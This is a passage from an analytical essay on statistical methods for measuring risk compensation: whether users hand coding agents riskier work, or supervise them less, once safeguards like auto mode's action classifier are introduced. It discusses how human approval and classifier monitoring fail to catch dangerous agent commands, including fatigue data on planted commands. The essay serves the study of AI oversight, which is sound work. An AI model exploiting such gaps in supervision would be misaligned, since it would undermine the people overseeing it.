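The safeguard therefore adds 0.3 points with the old model and 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 points with the new one. An interaction like this is plausible because users may want both a capable model and a safeguard before they leave an agent running for hours. Anthropic promotes auto mode as making models such as Opus 5 more practical to use this way.

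If the company had given everyone the new model and the safeguard on the same day, M and G would be equal for every user. The regression could then estimate only the sum of the last three coefficients, 1.4 points. Attributing all 1.4 points to a safeguard that stops 80% of harmful actions would give an offset share of about 12%. The correct figure for users of the new model is about 6%, because the safeguard raises their risky share only from 3.6% to 4.4%.

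With four equal groups, estimating the interaction as precisely as the safeguard's average effect takes four times as many users. The test should also run for well over six weeks if users respond to better models as slowly as Cursor's did. A company that doesn't want to withhold a better model for that long could randomise only the default model, as in an encouragement design.

Some companies already test model assignment on real users. Cursor evaluated its router, which chooses models for users, on held-out data and then on live traffic. But if users don't know which model they have, the test doesn't measure how they respond to the model's announcement.

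### Pinned models and earlier releases

When a company cannot randomise the model, analysts can study users who keep the same one. Customers who use Anthropic's API name a model in each request, so they can stay on, or "pin", an older version after a new one comes out. Analysts could compare how behaviour changes among pinned users who gain the safeguard and among those who do not. Users must have pinned their model before the safeguard was announced. Dropping everyone who later upgraded would remove people whose plans became more ambitious, possibly because of the safeguard.

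Customers who pin a model may be unusually cautious, like people on old versions of the software. Pinning the agent's model doesn't necessarily pin the classifier that reviews its actions. A model's name may not identify a fixed version either. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes training the company's Composer model on user interactions, which can produce a new version every five hours. Logs therefore need to include the exact version of both the agent's model and the classifier.

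Analysts can also estimate the usual effect of a new model from releases that came without a safeguard. Suppose three such releases raised the risky share by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 points within eight weeks, an average of 0.5. If a release with both a new model and a safeguard raises it by 1.4 points, subtracting the average attributes 0.9 points to the safeguard. But with only three such varied releases to go on, a 95% prediction interval for the next one extends about 1.8 points either side of the average, so the new model alone could explain the whole 1.4 points.

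A comparison group makes it easier to separate the effect of a safeguard from that of a model upgrade. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic's Pro and Max subscribers both got Opus 4.7 and the higher reasoning default, but only Max subscribers got auto mode. Auto mode did not reach all Claude Code users until 10 July, which left up to 12 weeks to compare the two groups. Anthropic could subtract the change in task risk among Pro subscribers from the change among all Max subscribers, whether or not they turned auto mode on.

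Max subscribers may respond more strongly to any new model, since they pay for heavier use. The release of Opus 4.6 can be used to estimate this difference, because neither group had auto mode then. Suppose the risky share rose by 0.1 percentage points more among Max than Pro subscribers after Opus 4.6, and by 0.4 points more after Opus 4.7. The estimated effect of offering auto mode would be the difference, 0.3 points. This assumes that, without auto mode, both releases would have changed the gap between the plans by the same amount, which is uncertain because Opus 4.7 also came with the new reasoning default.

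### Replaying fixed tasks

A company can measure how much the agent itself has changed by running the old and new models on the same recorded requests, starting from the same project files. Since the tasks are fixed, any difference beyond chance must come from the agent. Cursor's published benchmark scores illustrate how large such differences can be. In November 2026, Anthropic's models scored from 37.5% for Haiku 5.5 to 56.5% for Fable 5.2. But to detect risk compensation, the company has to count dangerous attempts in these runs as well as successful tasks.

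In an invented replay of 10,000 tasks, the old model attempts a dangerous action in 400 and the new model in 280, a ratio of 0.70. In real use, the rate of dangerous attempts per task rises by 5% after the release. Because

change in live attempts = change due to the agent × change due to the tasks

the change due to the tasks is 1.05 ÷ 0.70 = 1.5. Users are handing over tasks that are 50% more likely to lead to a dangerous attempt, although the raw rate has hardly moved. Allowing for chance in the replay puts this increase between about 30% and 75%. The replay cannot determine whether users chose riskier tasks because of the model or because of the safeguard, so analysts still need one of the comparisons described above.

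The new model may improve less on the riskier tasks that users now delegate than on the tasks they delegated before. Analysts should therefore run both models on tasks from before and after the release. They can also run both versions of the safeguard classifier on both models' actions, to separate improvements in the classifier from changes in how easy the agent's actions are to review.

A replay has no user to answer the agent's questions, and Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company would have to give both models the same answers or grade only the steps before the first question. It would also need copies of outside services so that the agent doesn't send real emails. Anthropic advises users to adjust their prompts for Opus 4.7, so old prompts can put the new model at a disadvantage.

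Recorded tasks may also end up in a new model's training data. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that Cursor regularly refreshes its benchmark tasks, partly to reduce this risk. But scores from different task sets are not comparable, so the company has to rerun the old model after each refresh.

### Why controlling for the chosen model can mislead

An analyst might instead compare users with and without the safeguard who use the same model. This comparison can mislead if the safeguard affects which model people choose. According to AI Productivity, auto mode at first worked only with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so people on older models had to upgrade to use it. Someone who feels protected may also choose a stronger model for a more ambitious task, so their choice of model would partly reflect the work they plan to delegate.

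Suppose a company randomises a safeguard among three equally large types of user, whose risky shares would be 5%, 4% and 3% without it. The safeguard raises each share by 0.2 percentage points. It also leads the second type to use the stronger model, which only the first type would use otherwise.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the stronger model | 5.0% | 4.7% | −0.3 points |
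| Users of the weaker model | 3.5% | 3.2% | −0.3 points |
| All users | 4.0% | 4.2% | +0.2 points |

Every type of user takes more risk with the safeguard, but the average risky share falls among users of each model. This happens because the middle group moves from the weaker model, where its risky share was above average, to the stronger one, where it is below average. Comparing all users by assignment gives the correct estimate of +0.2 points, while a regression that controls for the chosen model would give −0.3.

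Even without this sorting, controlling for the model users chose would remove part of their response to the safeguard. If the safeguard leads people to a stronger model and they then delegate riskier work, the extra risk is an effect of the safeguard and should count toward the offset. Analysts can safely adjust for the model each person used before the safeguard was announced, or for a model the company assigned at random. To measure how users would respond if the safeguard could not change their model, analysts would need the factorial test with each user's model fixed.

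## Changing users and tasks

A product's averages can move when its mix of users changes, even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose 1.5% of veteran users' actions are irreversible, compared with 0.5% of newcomers', and each group accounts for half of all actions. The average is 1.0%. If newcomers grow to three quarters of the activity and each group's rate stays the same, the average falls to 0.75%.

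Agent products grow fast enough for changes in who uses them to matter. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in June, over six times as many as when the desktop app launched in February. About 20% were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The number of active users grew more than fivefold over the same months, so at least four in five of the later users were not active at the start. The rise in that share therefore doesn't establish that the original users began submitting longer tasks.

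### Splitting a change in two

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate changes within groups from changes in the groups' sizes. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set it out, the two parts are

within groups = sum of (average share of activity × change in rate)

composition = sum of (average rate × change in share of activity)

where each average is taken over the two periods. In this invented example, both groups take more risk after a safeguard launches:

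| | Share of actions before | Share of actions after | Irreversible before | Irreversible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 50% | 25% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Newcomers | 50% | 75% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The calculation is then

within groups = 0.375 × 0.3 + 0.625 × 0.1 = +0.175 points

composition = 1.65 × (−0.25) + 0.55 × 0.25 = −0.275 points

and the two add up to the observed fall of 0.1 points. Someone who saw only the bottom row would think users had become a tenth more careful, when the irreversible share had risen by a fifth in both groups. If the safeguard caused that rise and stops 80% of harmful actions, the offset share is 5%, but the bottom row would give −2.5%.

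Kitagawa also had a three-part version. In this example, the change in rates at the old shares contributes +0.20 points, the change in shares at the old rates contributes −0.25, and the interaction between the two changes contributes −0.05. The interaction is negative because the group whose rate rose most also shrank. The two-part version splits the interaction equally between the other two parts.

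The method needs only each group's rates and shares, so a company could publish a decomposition without releasing anyone's records. But the method can't identify a cause, and a new model could account for the whole +0.175. The newcomer row also covers partly different people before and after the launch, so even its rise from 0.5% to 0.6% could come from a change in who was in the group.

### What moved Anthropic's averages

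Anthropic offers two possible reasons why Claude Code's longest turns became shorter in early 2026. One is that the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and the larger, more varied population may have changed the distribution of turn lengths. Newcomers with shorter turns could cause the drop even if established users' turns stayed the same length. Suppose one in 1,000 of the established users' turns lasts over 45 minutes, and newcomers account for half of all turns but never come close to 45 minutes. Then only one turn in 2,000 exceeds 45 minutes, and the overall 99.9th percentile drops to the established users' 99.8th.

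Anthropic also suggests that people returned from the holidays and replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. That would be a change in tasks among the same users. Restricting the data to people who were already users in December would remove the effect of newcomers but not the effect of the holidays. Removing the holiday effect requires a comparison group that went through the same holidays.

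Users can also stay with a product but move some of their tasks elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) estimated the value of the average task on Claude.ai, its chat product, from the hourly wages of Americans who do such work. The estimate fell from $49.30 in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, mostly because simple factual questions increased and coding moved to the API. New, more casual users also contributed to the shift.

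The type of work also changes quickly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Deployment can affect live systems, so this shift could raise the irreversibility mix even if no safeguard had launched. The average session's task value rose 27%, as mentioned earlier, which was less than the rise for building (43%), operating (34%) or fixing (32%). Either other kinds of work gained less, or the mix moved towards lower-value work.

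Usage can shift within existing groups of users as well as through the arrival of new ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from within groups of people who had signed up at the same time.

### Whose behaviour counts most

A small share of users accounts for much of the usage of agent products. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of Cursor's users consumed nearly two thirds of all tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Heavy users also work differently. Among the most engaged users, 86.6% had started a new agent chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

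The choice of weights can therefore make the estimated response several times larger or smaller. Suppose the irreversible share rises from 2.0% to 2.6% among the heaviest tenth of users and stays at 1.0% among everyone else. The heavy users' share of tokens below roughly matches Cursor's, and the other numbers are invented.

| Average weighted by | Heavy users' weight | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
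| User | 10% | 1.10% | 1.16% | 5% |
| Session | 40% | 1.40% | 1.64% | 17% |
| Token | 67% | 1.67% | 2.07% | 24% |

Weighting users equally shows how the typical user responded. To estimate total harm, analysts should weight by actions, because each irreversible action could cause harm regardless of how much text surrounds it. The weights should come from activity before the launch. If heavy users run more agents once they feel protected, weights from after the launch would mix the growth in their activity with the change in its riskiness. The harm formula already includes that growth in N.

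Concentration also reduces precision. If actions were as concentrated as Cursor's tokens, an action-weighted average over 10,000 users would be at best as precise as an average over about 2,200 equally active users.

### Task mix as a confounder and a response

Analysts have good reason to compare users who do similar work, because a group that happens to be migrating databases this quarter will start taking riskier actions whether or not it has a safeguard. But adjusting for the tasks people chose after the launch removes part of their response to the safeguard from the estimate, as adjusting for their choice of model does. Economists call a variable a "bad control" if it affects the trend in the outcome and the treatment can change it.

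An invented example shows both dangers. Operations engineers make up 60% of the users who get a safeguard and 20% of the comparison group. During migration season, the irreversible share would rise without the safeguard by 0.5 percentage points among operations engineers and 0.1 points among other developers. The safeguard adds 0.2 points in both roles. All these increases occur because users do more work on live systems, and the irreversible share within each type of task stays the same.

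| Analysts adjust for | Estimated effect of the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.36 points |
| Type of task after the launch | 0 |
| Job role before the launch | +0.20 points |

Without adjustment, the protected group's irreversible share rises by 0.54 points and the comparison group's by 0.18, so the estimate includes some of the migration season's effect. Adjusting for task type removes the estimated response. Only the comparison within job roles gives the correct estimate.

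Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, show that the usual advice to leave bad controls out is also wrong when the variable matters for the trend, as it does in the first row. Their example is the effect of losing a job on earnings. Workers' occupations influence how their earnings would have grown had they kept their jobs, but losing a job can push people into worse occupations. Their methods produced estimates roughly 30% smaller than those from either including occupation or leaving it out. Judged by those estimates, both approaches overstated the effect.

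Analysts need to hold fixed the work people would have done without the safeguard, but nobody observes this for protected users. Caetano and colleagues give conditions under which pre-launch work is a sufficient substitute. One condition is that, without the safeguard, protected and unprotected users with the same pre-launch history would have gone on to do the same mix of tasks. This fails if only one group had already scheduled a migration.

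If the schedule is in the data, a two-step method can use it. The analyst looks at unprotected users with the same history and the same schedule. Say 15% of them went on to work on live systems, where the irreversible share rose by 0.6 points, and it rose by 0.1 points for the rest. The expected rise for protected users without the safeguard is

0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.175 points

If 25% of the protected users actually worked on live systems, putting that figure into the formula would give 0.225 points, and the estimated response would be 0.05 points too low. Both approaches need records of the same users before and after the launch. If no such condition is plausible, the effect can't be recovered from the data.

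For an agent safeguard, this suggests some rules about what analysts may adjust for:

- **Pre-launch history** is safe if it ends before the announcement. It can include the user's earlier tasks, risk level and number of sessions.
- **Job role** is safe as recorded before the announcement. A role recorded later may reflect people whose jobs expanded because they could delegate more.
- **Assigned work**, such as tickets from a queue, is safe only if whoever fills the queue isn't reacting to the safeguard. A manager who assigns a database migration because rollback now exists is compensating on the team's behalf.
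- **Choices made after the launch** are not safe. These include the user's own tasks, session lengths, permission settings and the number of agents running at once.

Whether to adjust for task also depends on the question. Anthropic found that conversations on Claude.ai were about 5 points more likely to succeed for people who had signed up at least six months earlier, and about 3 points more likely when it compared conversations about the same task. The other 2 points are part of the effect of experience if experience teaches people which tasks to bring, but not if early adopters simply had more suitable jobs.

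### Following the same people

To keep newcomers out of the average, analysts can follow a fixed panel of everyone who was active in, say, the eight weeks before the announcement. The panel still needs a comparison group because its members gain experience over time. It also becomes less representative of all users as others join. If the number of users doubled, as Claude Code's did, the panel would cover at most half of them.

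The average can also change because users leave. Suppose a fifth of users have an irreversible share of 0.5%, the rest have 1.0%, and all are equally active. If the careful fifth quits, the average rises from 0.9% to 1.0% with no change in anyone's behaviour. Comparing only the people who stayed, before and after the launch, avoids this error, but the new safeguard can affect who stays. If it annoys careful users into leaving, or keeps reckless ones who would have left after an accident, the people who stayed in the protected group are no longer comparable with those who stayed in the other group.

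A safer measure is the number of irreversible actions per person on the original list, counting zero for anyone who has left. Unlike a percentage of actions, this number is defined for someone who takes no actions. A zero for someone who has left means only that their risk no longer appears in this product's logs, since they may be doing the same work with a rival's agent.

Where a panel is impossible, for example because the logs contain a fresh sample of users each month, analysts can reweight the later users to resemble the earlier ones:

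weight = group's share before ÷ group's share after

In the first table, veterans get a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.25 = 2 and newcomers 0.50 ÷ 0.75 = 0.67. The reweighted average after the launch is 1.2%, which is 0.2 points above the original 1.0%. The weights can correct only for characteristics in the data, and people who have just joined have no history to match on. The only characteristics available for them may be the job role or type of organisation recorded at sign-up.

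### Difference-in-differences with a changing population

A comparison group doesn't solve the problem if its membership changes differently from that of the group being studied. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) illustrates this with research on music sales and Napster, the early file-sharing service. Early internet users were younger, richer and more technically skilled than later ones, who may have spent less on recorded music even without Napster. A study that ignored this change could attribute too much of the fall in spending to Napster.

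Many standard estimators for data that sample different people before and after a launch assume that the population stays the same, so they pool users' characteristics from both periods. Sant'Anna and Xu drop that assumption. They make the usual difference-in-differences comparison separately for each type of user, then average the effects over the protected users present after the launch.

The two approaches give different answers when some users respond more than others. Suppose the safeguard raises veterans' irreversible share by 0.3 points and newcomers' by 0.1, as in the first table. The average effect is 0.20 points in the original population and 0.15 in the population after the launch, a quarter of which is veterans. An estimator that pools equal samples from before and after the launch gives 0.175. None of these numbers is wrong in itself, but analysts have to state which population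 their estimate describes.

If the population hasn't changed, the estimate that drops this assumption is less precise than the one that keeps it, and the loss of precision grows with the variation in how users respond. Sant'Anna and Xu therefore propose a test of whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. They tried it on a study of tariffs and corruption in trade between South Africa and Mozambique and found no significant difference. An agent company could run the same test, although with a small sample it may miss a difference that matters. The method also requires every type of user to appear in both groups and both periods. If lawyers began using the agent only after the launch, the company has no earlier data on them for comparison.

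### Users who come because of the safeguard

A safeguard may attract new users. For example, a bank that had banned agents may allow its employees to use them once the agents run in a sandbox. These new users add exposure even if no existing user takes more risk.

In the earlier invented example, a user whose behaviour didn't change caused 0.068 harmful actions a week without the safeguard and 0.0136 with it. For 1,000 users, that is a fall from 68 to 13.6. If the safeguard attracts another 500 people who behave the same way, they add 6.8, and the product's total is 20.4. An analyst who put product totals into the offset formula would get an offset of 12.5% (6.8 ÷ 54.4), even though none of the original users had compensated.

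I would report this entry effect separately, because its meaning depends on what the new users did before. If they used a rival's unprotected agent with the same risks, they would have caused 34 harmful actions a week by staying with it, so switching prevents about 27 of them. If they did the work by hand, the agent's harmful actions have to be compared with the users' own earlier mistakes, which no agent's logs contain.

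A trial that randomises existing accounts can't measure the entry effect, because newcomers didn't have accounts when it began. A company could launch and advertise the safeguard first in randomly chosen regions, then compare both sign-ups and harm with the other regions. It should also decide in advance how to treat new users at existing customers. If a firm already uses the agent and gives it to its sales staff after rollback is added, a panel of existing users would exclude them, while a panel of organisations would include their actions in the firm's response.

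## User experience and habituation

People tend to check an agent less as they get used to it, even if their tasks stay the same. Over weeks of use, they learn what the agent does well and stop approving each action individually. Within a single session, they tire of prompts and read each one less carefully. A night's rest should restore their attention, but it doesn't undo what they have learned. Both changes can happen without a new safeguard, so an analyst who follows the same users before and after a safeguard launches can mistake them for risk compensation.

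### Supervision over months of use

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Auto mode did not exist yet, so it can't have caused the rise. Part of the rise may reflect the default, since everyone began with manual approval and could only move away from it.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Alternatively, users may check less overall, with the extra interruptions only partly making up for it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more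 often".

Some of the rise in interruptions would occur even if users were no more watchful. With manual approval, a user can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but with full auto-approval the user has to interrupt it. Suppose people at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with auto-approval. Moving from 20% to 40% auto-approval would then raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. A gap that large between the modes seems unlikely, but Anthropic could check by publishing the interruption rate for each mode.

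Anthropic also notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. None of the common reasons for interrupting is specifically about preventing harm, though some corrections probably did prevent it.

The monitoring explanation is plausible for code, which people can test and review before release. But the curves don't show whether experienced users catch as many harmful actions as beginners. To find out, analysts would need the share of harmful actions that users stopped by any means, at each level of experience.

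### The users who remain

The curve also compares different people. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the users who get there. The auto-approval rate would then double without anyone becoming more trusting. This is realistic because people who don't have to answer prompts can run more sessions.

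Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) warn of the same problem in *Novelty and Primacy*, a study of experiments at Microsoft. The people who have used a feature on many days are probably the most loyal users, so a trend across days of use can reflect who they are rather than a change in their behavior. Anthropic could check its curve by looking at the first 50 sessions of everyone who reached 750. If those users auto-approved only 20% of their early sessions, their behavior did change.

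More experienced users sometimes delegate less. On the chat product Claude.ai, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with Claude step by step. Anthropic notes that this comparison leaves out people who signed up long ago and have since quit. Because products and measures differ, analysts need to estimate how delegation changes with experience separately for each product.

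### Fatigue within a session

The best evidence on fatigue comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands overall. Anthropic reports that testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Even if only 100 testers saw a planted command that late, five refusals would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%, which is below the early rate of 17%.

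Auto mode's block rate did not vary with session length, which suggests that the later commands were not simply harder to recognise. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline in refusals comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position. The refusal rate could therefore fall even if no tester tired. Suppose careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 5%. If careful testers make up 60% of those who see the command early, the early refusal rate is 17%. If only hasty testers get through 50 prompts, the later rate is 5%.

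Randomising the position would not fully solve this, because a tester whose command is due at the 60th prompt might stop after 40 and never see it. Analysts should compare early and late positions only among testers who answered at least 60 prompts, provided that seeing the command doesn't affect how many prompts they answer.

The setting was artificial too. The testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, or less careful because they weren't working on their own code. People also do much better when they are looking for threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports that players caught about two thirds of the threats over 40,000 plays of a game, though they missed more under pressure. The game and the study used different commands, but the gap suggests that the testers' main problem was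 inattention rather than a lack of skill.

If the decline from 17% to 5% is entirely due to fatigue, the share of harmful actions that get past the user rises from 83% to 95%, a relative increase of about 14%. For a user who starts out catching two thirds of harmful actions, as the players did, a fall to 5% would nearly triple the harm.

A company can't plant dangerous commands in customers' work, but it can separate fatigue from learning by grouping approval prompts by the user's weeks of experience and each prompt's position in the session. The table gives invented figures for the share of approvals made too quickly for the user to have read the request.

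| | First 50 prompts of a session | Later prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First week of use | 20% | 40% |
| Twelfth week of use | 35% | 55% |

Here, eleven weeks of experience add 15 points, and being late in a session adds 20. If late-session prompts grow from 10% of all prompts in the first week to 50% in the twelfth, the overall share rises from 22% to 45%. Experience accounts for 15 of those 23 points, and longer sessions account for the other eight. Analysts should also follow the same users across the columns, because people who run long sessions may already be hasty.

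A safeguard that removes most prompts also reduces fatigue, since someone who sees three prompts in a session tires less than someone who sees 50. To test whether trust in the safeguard has made people careless, analysts should therefore compare how users with and without it respond to the first few prompts of a session.

### Date, sign-up and tenure

To remove ordinary learning from a before-and-after comparison, an analyst might put three variables into a regression: the calendar date, the user's sign-up date and the user's tenure, meaning the time since sign-up. The regression can't estimate a separate linear trend for each, because

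date = sign-up date + tenure

Anyone who knows two of these knows the third. In this invented example, the figures are the share of sessions with full auto-approval.

| | In week 8 | In week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up in week 0 | 28% | 32% |
| Signed up in week 4 | 24% | 28% |
| Signed up in week 8 | 20% | 24% |

One explanation is that everyone starts at 20% and gains a percentage point with each week of experience. Another is that experience has no effect, product improvements add a point a week for everyone, and each week's new users are a point more cautious than the previous week's. The first predicts 20 + tenure and the second predicts 20 + date − sign-up date. Tenure is date minus sign-up date, so the two predictions are the same in every cell.

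More data of the same kind will not help. Statistical software usually drops one of the three variables, and which one it drops determines whether the analyst reports an effect of experience or of calendar time.

Sudden changes are easier to identify. If auto-approval jumps by five points in the launch week among users of every tenure, no combination of linear trends can produce that jump. But risk compensation probably grows with trust, so it would appear as a slow rise after the launch, which looks much more like the trends analysts can't separate.

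### Comparing users at the same stage

Analysts can compare people who reached a given tenure before the launch with people who reached it afterward. The invented figures below show the share of requested tasks that a grader rates as risky. Only the second group's week-eight figure comes from after the launch.

| | Third week of use | Eighth week of use |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up 16 weeks before launch | 3.0% | 3.6% |
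| Signed up 4 weeks before launch | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The later group rose by 1.1 points, but the earlier group rose by 0.6 points over the same stage without the safeguard, so more than half of the later group's rise could be ordinary learning. Subtracting the earlier group's rise leaves 0.5 points. Comparing the two groups only in their eighth week would give a difference of 0.7 points, but the later group was already 0.2 points higher before the launch.

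The comparison still assumes that, without the safeguard, both groups would have become more adventurous at the same pace. This is the parallel trends assumption, applied to weeks of use instead of calendar weeks. It fails if a better model came out between the two periods, or if later sign-ups learn faster because colleagues teach them. Analysts can test it on two groups that both reached their eighth week before the launch.

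Tenure should be measured in weeks, although Anthropic's curve uses sessions. If a safeguard leads people to run more sessions, they reach their 200th session sooner, so comparing users at equal session counts would control for part of their response to the safeguard.

Random assignment avoids the problem, because the groups then have the same mix of sign-up dates and tenures on every calendar date.

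### Google's method for measuring learned behaviour

A randomised test measures the total effect of a safeguard, but analysts may also want to know whether people have formed habits that will outlast the safeguard. Google faced a similar question about search advertising. People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, but the number of clicks also depends on how many advertisements Google is currently showing.

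Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a way to isolate what users have learned. Google shows two random groups different advertising, usually for about three months, and then gives both groups the same treatment. Any remaining difference must come from their past experience. Google also compares the groups under the same treatment before the test, to check that they started out alike.

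This design can measure learning only after the treatment ends. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a second group. Each day, Google draws a new set of people who normally see the old advertising and shows them the new advertising for that day. Comparing them with the long-exposed group on the same day shows learning as it develops. Across ten changes to the advertising, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Google later cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half, partly because of these findings.

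Hohnhold and O'Brien note in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that the method also works outside advertising. To apply it to an agent, a company could give a random half of its users auto mode for twelve weeks while the others keep manual approval, then show everyone the same prompts for six weeks. It could keep the classifier running behind the prompts to block dangerous actions, so that nobody loses protection. The table gives invented results for the risk of newly requested tasks.

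| | Last week of the trial | First week of equal treatment | Sixth week of equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had auto mode | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Had manual approval | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Gap | 0.8 points | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

Half of the response disappeared as soon as the mode changed, and the rest persisted as a habit that had mostly faded by the sixth week. Even if the gap had closed at once, the users would still have compensated during the trial. Similarly, a driver who slows down in a car without anti-lock brakes may have been compensating in a car with them. The full response is the 0.8 points measured in the trial itself, because Google's test measures only the part that persists.

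The company would have to ensure that both groups get the same treatment. During the trial, manual users would keep adding "don't ask again" rules while auto mode users added few, so the manual group would then see fewer prompts. Suspending all rules created since the trial began would fix this. Analysts should also exclude tasks that users started during the trial, because users who continue a half-finished migration aren't making a new choice.

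Users may find it more acceptable if the company equalises the groups by giving auto mode to the waiting half than by taking it away from the other half. The company can then compare people who have had auto mode for twelve weeks with people who have just received it. A staggered rollout in random order provides this comparison without extra work. Switching people's modes every day, as Google did with advertisements, would annoy them. The company has to measure the gap between the groups early, before the newcomers catch up. The gap also excludes any response that begins on the first day, because both groups have already had that response.

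Sadeghi and colleagues propose a simpler difference-in-differences estimate that needs only two groups and uses the first week of the trial as its baseline. Splitting the same number of users into two groups instead of 14 makes the estimate more precise. Its variance is a seventh as large if each user's behaviour has a correlation of 0.5 between periods. The estimate is less able to distinguish learning from seasonal effects, since a safeguard may matter more in a month when many users are migrating databases. It also leaves out the first week's response.

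### Novelty and the length of a test

Users' early responses to a product change often fade. In a Microsoft experiment that Sadeghi and colleagues describe, an application showed some users a special page after an update. That group viewed the regular page 5.1% less over the first three days, but by the third week the difference was 1.2% and no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, Microsoft replaced the Outlook button on its news site with one for a different mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, apparently because people kept expecting it to open Outlook. Similarly, a burst of mode switches after an agent's default changes may come from people looking for the old setting.

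A common model for both fading novelty and growing trust is

effect after t weeks = lasting effect + temporary part × e^(−βt)

where β sets how quickly the temporary part shrinks. If the temporary part is positive, the response starts high and falls. If it is negative, the response starts low and grows. A safeguard could produce both at once, and a single curve can't fit that, so analysts should estimate the first two weeks separately.

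If we assume that trust closes half the remaining distance to its final level every four weeks, a two-week test would capture 29% of the eventual response, an eight-week test 75%, and a twelve-week test 88%. The assumed rate fits the four to six weeks that Cursor's users took to hand better models more complex work. Claude Code's plans had different defaults for five to six and a half weeks, which would have been long enough for only 58% to 68% of the response to develop.

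Twelve weeks from each user's first exposure is therefore a reasonable minimum, and it matches the length of Google's studies. If the response is still growing in the last four weeks, the test should continue. Occasional users may need longer, because someone who opens the agent twice a month will have had only about six chances to learn from it.

Extrapolating from a shorter test is risky. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a two-week experiment in which the temporary effect halved about every two days, so it had almost disappeared by the end. The two-group method estimated β at 0.34 (standard error 0.05), close to the true value of 0.33. The method with many groups estimated it at 0.58 (standard error 2.1). In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) combine all available comparisons between groups that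 started at different times. In their simulations, this made the confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's method. But even a precise curve for the first two weeks can't be used to detect a response that begins in the sixth.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) instead predicts a new experiment's long-term effect from its early results and a large collection of completed experiments. No such collection exists for agent safeguards, and past tests of page layouts would be a poor guide to how people come to trust a classifier.

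Longer tests give more people time to leave. In a simulation by Simionato and colleagues, extra advertisements had almost no lasting effect on clicks per active user but reduced total clicks because users quit. The count per person originally assigned, with zeros for those who have left, is therefore especially important in a long safeguard test.

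## Spillover between users in teams

Most of the comparisons so far assume that one user's safeguard doesn't affect how other users behave. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference". It often fails among colleagues, who share code, settings and reviewers. If a protected developer's new habits spread to unprotected teammates, those teammates no longer show how people behave without the safeguard.

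### How a safeguard affects people who don't have it

Spillover happens most directly through a shared settings file. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code settings file committed to a repository applies to everyone who clones it, though some settings take effect only after each person marks the folder as trusted. Claude Code combines the lists of allowed commands from different files, so a teammate's own list can add to the shared one but not shorten it. Suppose a developer who feels safe in a new sandbox commits a rule that allows any Python command. Teammates without the sandbox then see fewer prompts, and their auto-approve rates rise even though they didn't choose the rule. Analysts should count such a rule as a grant by the person who committed it.

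Some of a user's choices don't spread to teammates. Claude Code saves "don't ask again" approvals in an uncommitted local file, and a project's settings file can't turn on auto mode. Before version 2.1.257, however, a project file could start sessions in bypass mode. Administrators can also change settings for a whole company, and users can't override these settings in their own files. If an administrator makes auto mode the default halfway through a trial, that company no longer has a control group.

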